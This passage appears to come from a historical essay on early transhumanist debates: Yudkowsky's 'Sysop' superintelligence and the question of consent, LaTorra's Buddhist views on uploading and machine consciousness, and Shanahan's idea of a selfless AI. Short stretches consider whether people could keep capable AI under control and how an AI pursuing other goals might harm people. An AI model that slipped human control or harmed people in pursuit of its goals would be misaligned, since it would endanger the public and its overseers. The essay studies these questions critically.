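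Alex Future Bokov proposed something closer to the consensus that Emlyn wanted. His "EarthWeb" would combine the judgements of people all over the world through markets and reputations. He thought it would be easier to build than a Sysop and friendly to human goals by definition. Yudkowsky predicted "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume". He said that even well-meaning people, himself included, were not clever enough to hold such power, and that "even inaction is still a decision". He was right that doing nothing also exposes people to dangers they never accepted, so no course of action has everyone's consent. But people can still agree on a procedure for choosing between the dangers, and his only reasons for skipping that step were that it would be slow and that crowds reason badly.

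Many people would die during a delay. Yudkowsky reminded den Otter that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year. But if a Sysop had a 30 per cent chance of working and its failure killed all six billion people then alive, raising that chance by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average. A year of consultation would then be justified if it raised the chance by about one point, provided that nobody started a nanotechnology war or built a worse AI in the meantime, which Yudkowsky thought might happen.

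By March 2001 Yudkowsky was denying that anyone would lose any freedom. His "Standing Challenge", quoted by Jim Fehlinger, asked people to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that the Sysop would tell him what he could not do with computing material made by his own nanobots. Robert Bradbury suggested a concrete case, a conscious companion built to dismantle itself after a day, with a built-in memory of having agreed to this. Yudkowsky thought it was "probably child abuse", but he was not sure and could imagine a version that wronged nobody. If an act is impermissible, banning it takes away no freedom that people should have, and the Sysop would judge which acts are permissible. Emlyn objected that nobody had any idea what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how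 far one expected it to decide correctly, which replaced the question of consent with one about competence.

Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everybody wants. An AI that tried to know would have to process about as much information as the whole of society and grow whenever society did. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute answered in August 2001 that the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most complex single being in its domain. But Fehlinger had already seen that, to prevent conspiracies, the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients working together.

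Brian Atkins preferred to compare the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which rules certain things out without limiting what people build on top of it. But nine states had to ratify the Constitution before it took effect, and Americans can amend it, whereas Atkins left both decisions about the Sysop to the AI. He wrote that the Sysop would come into being only if a Friendly AI judged it best, and that the AI could change its mind later if the arrangement failed.

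The institute had by then removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website, and in December 2001 Yudkowsky told the list to consider the scenario "junked". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his goal for Friendly AI. Roughly, it should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree. This gives everyone's wishes some weight, but the fact that people would agree if they knew more does not mean they have consented.

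### "An offering, not an imposition"

LaTorra stated his own principle of consent much later, in the Patheos interview. When Peters asked for his message to bioconservatives, who oppose the transhumanist programme, LaTorra replied that transhumanism is "an offering, not an imposition", and that nobody should have to accept its technology into their "bodies, brains, or households". His example was the Amish, whom nobody forces to farm with tractors instead of horses. He evidently had personal enhancements in mind. The rule is clear for an implant, because someone who refuses one keeps their brain unaltered, even though they may lose a job to someone who accepts.

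Nobody could refuse a superintelligence in this way. Yudkowsky conceded that unmodified bodies could probably stay free of the Sysop, but everything around them would belong to it. Moving to another star would not help, because the starship would be made of the same controlled matter and its tools would make more of it. Yudkowsky quoted a list member who asked whether someone could escape by starting a separate universe. LaTorra had imagined his Olympians doing this, but nobody knows whether it is possible.

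People might also have no time to decide. In May 2001 Yudkowsky granted that slow, expensive implants might respect cultural differences, but he expected the last hunter-gatherers to "join the transhuman club" on the same day he did. He meant that nobody would be too poor to take part. Amish communities, however, may watch a new technology for years before deciding whether to allow it.

Read literally, LaTorra's principle permits any superintelligence that stays out of people's bodies, brains and homes, so it covers little of what such a machine could do to them. If it means that nobody should have to live under a technology they have not accepted, one person could veto a superintelligence for everyone, including people dying of diseases it might cure. The alternative is to decide collectively, by a vote or by the broad consensus that Emlyn asked for, but then the losing side has to live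 with the result. LaTorra's principle of individual choice does not address how to make that collective decision.

The Amish, too, depend on the restraint of a more powerful society. Wisconsin prosecuted and fined Amish parents who would not send their children to school beyond the eighth grade, but the parents won on appeal, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force them to. A superintelligence with the right goals might also protect people who wanted nothing to do with it, and a Sysop that let nobody harm another person without consent would even have enforced much of LaTorra's principle. But people living under a Sysop would have had no higher authority to appeal to.

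## Machine consciousness and the limits of what technology can give

Mourning for Chislenko, whom the list called Sasha, prompted LaTorra's messages on machine minds in May 2000. Chislenko had hoped to upload himself into a worldwide computer network, but he died without being uploaded or frozen. On 11 May, in *Our friend Sasha*, LaTorra (2000) wrote that part of him hoped Sasha's mind still lived on some machine connected to the internet. He thought this unlikely because he doubted that the computers of the time could host "human-level information processing".

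The doubt agreed with a common estimate by Moravec, who put the brain's capacity at about 100 trillion operations a second. The fastest computer in May 2000 performed two or three trillion. In 2022 the fastest machine passed a million trillion, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. If Moravec was right, speed is no longer the obstacle, but speed alone does not show that a machine can host anyone's mind.

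### Rebirth in a computer

LaTorra took the idea of rebirth in a machine from the Dalai Lama. He sent Chislenko a passage from *Gentle Bridges*, a book about a meeting between the Dalai Lama and Western scientists, and it appeared on Chislenko's website. LaTorra summarized the Dalai Lama as saying that a person who had long worked with a sufficiently advanced computer might reincarnate into it, though people would have to wait and see. New Savanna's *Could the Dali Lama Reincarnate in a Computer?* (2016) reproduces the exchange, which supports this summary. But the Dalai Lama laughed as he described the reborn scientist, and he claimed only that he could not rule it out.

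The Dalai Lama also held that no cognition can begin without an earlier stream of cognition, a condition LaTorra left out. In the excerpt in Phayul's *Computers and The Buddha Nature*, he accepted matter only as "a cooperative cause" of consciousness. He denied that a chess program shows consciousness by beating the mediocre player who wrote it. On this view, engineers cannot create a conscious mind but can at most build a body for one that already exists, and a superintelligence that no such stream had entered would experience nothing.

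Another list member, Dan Fabulich, pointed out that Buddhists believe in rebirth as grasshoppers, which lack the processing power to host a human. LaTorra replied on 12 May that people reach human birth by gradual improvement over earlier lives as animals, and that slipping back is extremely rare. The early Buddhist discourses are less reassuring, comparing a fallen being's chance of regaining human birth to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its head through a yoke adrift on the sea. LaTorra also missed Fabulich's point that if a person can be reborn as a grasshopper, rebirth in a weak computer might be possible too.

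LaTorra then explained what supposedly passes from one life to the next. Under anatta there is no indivisible soul to make the journey. Instead an energy moves between lives as momentum moves between billiard balls, where the first ball stops dead and the second rolls on. The energy of an advanced person can also pass to several people at once, each with a part of it. His example was the Tibetan lama Jamgon Kongtrul, who was said to have continued as five people. (LaTorra placed him in the twentieth century, but he lived in the nineteenth.)

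The billiard-ball comparison fits the five successors, since a ball that strikes several others shares its momentum among them. It fits uploading badly because a ball passes on only its motion. That describes a life that continues without its memories, which uploading is meant to preserve. The first ball also has to stop, while a computer might copy a living person and leave the original unchanged. Five copies would each have all of the person's memories rather than a share of them.

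LaTorra concluded that "by Buddhist logic" a human consciousness could move to any suitable vehicle, human or not. With that phrase and "as the Buddhists have it", he presented the doctrine as other people's belief. In these messages he expressed only doubt and hope of his own. He did accept that there is no self in an undated statement in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael LaTorra, M.A*. By 2014 he also affirmed rebirth, telling an audience that people already live for ever but do not remember their previous lives.

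### How anyone could tell

After stating the doctrine, LaTorra asked how tightly the parts of a computing system must be linked to host a human consciousness, and whether a distributed system, or the internet, could do it. He also asked how fast such a consciousness would think, and how anyone would know if a human consciousness had moved to the internet.

Speed is the easiest of these to deal with. A signal crosses a brain in a few hundredths of a second, but takes about a fifth of a second to travel through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth and back. A mind that needed that round trip at every step could take at most about five steps a second.

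Engineers could test whether a distributed system can do the processing by running a detailed brain simulation on one and comparing its behaviour with a person's, but this would not show that the system was conscious. Studies of people offer some evidence about how closely the parts must be linked, because communication between distant areas of the cortex breaks down under anaesthesia. But the theories that explain such findings have different implications for machines. Some researchers think the right organisation of information is enough, whatever the hardware. Supporters of integrated information theory think the physical connections themselves matter, so a perfect simulation of a conscious brain might experience nothing.

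Someone looking for Sasha on the internet could ask for a fact that only he knew, such as the password to an encrypted file. Tibetan searchers use a similar test when they ask a child to pick out a dead lama's possessions. A correct answer would show that information had survived, but not that anyone was experiencing it. If LaTorra was right that people forget their previous lives, a wrong answer would show little.

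The Dalai Lama expected time to settle the matter, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that people will have built thousands or millions of "disputably conscious" AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

On 11 May Bonnie, who would soon object to leashed AI, had suggested more hopefully that human minds might be fragments of a greater intelligence, able to use only a small part of their potential while in a body. If so, a superhuman intelligence could express more of the "ultimate consciousness" than a human being can. As evidence, Bonnie cited personal experience of trances, which had seemed to give access to a kind of super-database. LaTorra said the idea of fragments was consistent with Buddhist beliefs, but he thought it was an open question whether superhuman AI would be such an opportunity or a cause for alarm.

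The two views were further apart than he suggested. Jamgon Kongtrul's successors were supposedly parts of one earlier person, not of a universal mind, and many Buddhists reject a universal mind as firmly as an individual soul. Bonnie also assumed that greater intelligence brings greater consciousness, which does not follow if a chess program can win without being conscious. A conscious AI would not necessarily be safe either, so LaTorra could leave the question of machine consciousness open and still fear that AIs would eliminate humanity.

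### What technology can do for practice

LaTorra's later work was about human minds. In *Trans-Spirit* (LaTorra, 2005), first presented in 2004, he proposed a research programme to explain spiritual experiences scientifically and learn to induce them at will. He wanted researchers to explain practices such as meditation by what happens in the body and brain, and to ignore theology for the time being. Such research might show why a Christian has a vision of Christ and a Hindu in a similar state has one of Krishna.

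In the same paper, he called dualism, the belief in a mind or soul separate from the body, scientifically implausible. This is hard to reconcile with his message from 2000, in which a dead man's consciousness might move to a computer. Denying that the soul is permanent does not resolve this, because something would still have to leave the body and reach the machine.

The evidence that a device could induce such experiences was also weak. LaTorra cited the neuroscientist Michael Persinger, who linked the temporal lobes to the feeling of an invisible presence and reported producing that feeling with weak magnetic fields. In a double-blind test by Swedish researchers, the subjects' suggestibility predicted what they felt, but the magnetic fields did not.

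Even a working device might not have produced what LaTorra meant by Enlightenment. He followed the thirteenth-century Zen master Dogen, who taught that sitting in meditation is itself the realisation. LaTorra wrote that Enlightenment is "simply being awake and knowing that you are awake", and that it reveals no secret knowledge. In *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha*, Evans (2014) argued that it is a mistake to treat Zen meditation as a tool for becoming more than human, and quoted LaTorra's research programme as an example. This criticism applies more to the programme than to LaTorra's broader views, since he had taken much the same position from Dogen and had warned that greed for Enlightenment gets in its way.

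LaTorra could therefore propose to induce spiritual experiences and still doubt the "Enlightenment Machine". In the Patheos interview, he said that some transhumanists dreamed of a device that would turn anyone into a Buddha. He did not think it possible, but he would change his mind if someone demonstrated one. It is hard to say what would count as a demonstration. Brain scans could show that a user's brain now resembled an experienced meditator's, and long observation could show that the user had become calmer and kinder. But if Enlightenment has no informational content, nobody can test for it by asking what the user has learned.

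LaTorra, in *Where is Heaven?*, a talk of 2014, gave a more general reason why technology has limits. He described transhumanism as the gradual improvement of the world by human effort, and as "satisficing", which means looking through the alternatives until one is good enough. It could lead to better and better "paradises", but not to "heaven", the ultimate good. Even in the highest of the 31 planes of existence in Buddhist cosmology, where beings live for 80,000 great eons, they eventually die. His argument was roughly this:

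1. Whatever depends on conditions comes to an end, and so cannot satisfy anyone completely.
2. Everything that technology produces depends on conditions.
3. Technology therefore cannot produce the ultimate good, which lies beyond all conditions.

Even an upload needs a working computer, so uploading would postpone death rather than defeat it, as the Singularitarians hoped it would. According to Borrmann (2023), in *Reflections on Perspectives of Transhumanism, Buddhist Transhumanism, and Buddhist Modernism*, LaTorra's 2015 article therefore ranked uploading as a temporary satisfaction, below liberation from rebirth.

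But the argument does not rule out an Enlightenment Machine. Meditation also depends on conditions, such as a healthy brain and a free hour, and LaTorra thought meditation could prepare people for awakening. An old Buddhist answer is that practice leads to nirvana without producing it, as a road leads to a mountain. A machine might lead to nirvana in the same way.

LaTorra expected technology to supply health, wealth and time. He told Peters that monks share the work of their communities so that they can meditate and study, and that "wealth without work, and health without worry" would give everyone the same chance. People would still need teachers who had reached the higher stages. Knowledge of the brain could help fit practices to individuals and steer some people away from meditation if it can harm them. Cannon recalled LaTorra's view that a longer life gives people more time to meet the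 right guru, and his remark that, for the Buddha, coming back over and over "is a pain in the neck".

Buddhist teachers commonly say that the gods of the higher planes are too comfortable to practise, and that human life is better suited to it because people suffer enough to want a way out. In his talk, LaTorra compared life on those planes to having more money, so a transhumanist paradise might have the same drawback. He was right that work and expense keep people from going on retreat. But Americans already spend about half their leisure time watching television, which suggests that many people would use additional free time for something other than retreats.

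Finding the right guru is also risky. In *Trans-Spirit*, LaTorra warned that cults lure people with the promise of Enlightenment. For evidence of abuse, he referred readers to sources that included an online archive on the movement of the American guru Adi Da Samraj. Yet in 2014 he presented Adi Da as an enlightened teacher and read out two followers' accounts of their visions of higher worlds. The Mormon Transhumanist Association describes LaTorra as a formal devotee. In his own 2005 protocol, he told researchers to ignore people's interpretations of such experiences and study the circumstances.

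### Attachment

Peters ended the interview by objecting that Buddhists seek detachment, while transhumanists exploit attachment for the sake of healing. He asked which a Buddhist transhumanist would prefer. The interview contains no reply, but LaTorra had addressed the choice in 2015. Prisco reports that LaTorra cited an old Buddhist saying that anyone who wants to walk in comfort should put on shoes instead of carpeting the world. LaTorra wrote that many transhumanists would rather carpet the world. He wanted to provide shoes for everyone and also make large regions soft enough to walk on barefoot.

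This is a reasonable answer if people keep wearing the shoes. But LaTorra also told Peters that transhumanists seek contentment by completely fulfilling their desires. By his own account in the 2014 talk, this cannot work, because even an experience that exceeds all expectations ends and the person is unsatisfied again. Satisficing would serve him better, because someone who stops at "good enough" is not trying to fulfil every desire. Yet in the Lifeboat statement he wanted to continue indefinitely and become "much more than I am now", and he named no point at which he would stop.

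Whether that wish was attachment depends on how he would have reacted if it were not granted. Buddhists distinguish craving from a wholesome desire to practise, and someone can want a longer life for practice while being ready to lose it. Borrmann argues that wanting to live for ever as an individual self is incompatible with the Buddhist aim of freedom from the delusion of selfhood, and that a person whose happiness depends on a device is hardly free. The argument about devices is too broad, since a monk with a pacemaker depends on it completely and can still seek liberation. The argument about the self is stronger, but it applies less to LaTorra, who did not treat an upload's bliss as the final goal. Tormen (2023), in *Buddhism Has Always Been Posthuman*, considers Buddhism open to human enhancement and thinks that its insights into the causes of suffering could guide transhumanism. Peters's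 objection therefore applies to some reasons for wanting the technology more than to the technology itself.

### Superintelligence without a self

*Trans-Spirit* and the 2014 talk do not mention superintelligence. Neither do Prisco's and Borrmann's accounts of the 2015 article, though uploading comes up. In the interview with Peters, LaTorra predicted a new "Axial Age", the philosopher Karl Jaspers's term for the period from 900 to 300 BCE, when the religious and philosophical systems that shaped later cultures emerged. He expected transhumanism and Buddhism to be part of it. It is too early to check the prediction, since Jaspers identified the original Axial Age more than two thousand years after it ended. It was Peters who then asked whether the arrival of a posthuman superintelligence would count as an Axial leap.

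LaTorra later hoped for a paradise in which machines do most of the work, but in 2000 he had doubted that people could keep capable AI under control. He did not explain in the talk or the interview why machines able to support everyone would keep serving people.

In *Satori Before Singularity*, whose title uses a Zen word for awakening, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) asked what an awakening might mean for the AI itself. He argued that people can hardly escape the sense of a separate self because evolution shaped them to protect an individual body. An AI need not have this inheritance. He imagined a society of AIs that regularly split and merge, with enough time in between for connected thought. Each would inherit memories from its predecessors, but none would have much of a biography of its own. Such a mind would more naturally conclude that "there is thought" than, as Descartes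 did, "I think, I am". It could then more easily reach what Shanahan called the post-reflective condition, in which questions about the survival of the self lose their importance.

These AIs resemble Jamgon Kongtrul's five successors, except that they are copied rather than reborn. Their existence would not refute LaTorra's doubt about the Enlightenment Machine, because an enlightened machine may be unable to enlighten anyone else. But it might refute his definition of the Singularity as AI that "inevitably grows". Shanahan suggested that a post-reflective AI might have no motive to improve itself or build successors, and the intelligence explosion would then stop. He allowed, however, that AI might become far more intelligent before reaching this condition, and that powerful and destructive AIs might never reach it. Shanahan called the paper "very speculative" in an interview (Bi, 2025,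 *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness*).

The AI systems of 2026 only partly match his picture. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, which resembles splitting, but the copies do not routinely merge their memories. Developers also train these models on human writing, which is full of people talking about themselves, so a model can learn the human idea of a self without any biological ancestry.

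An AI without a self could still be dangerous. It would have no self-interest to set it against people, but it might harm them while pursuing some other goal, as Yudkowsky's traffic controller would. Buddhists expect a Buddha to be compassionate as well as selfless, but Shanahan gave no reason to think an AI that lost its sense of self would become compassionate.
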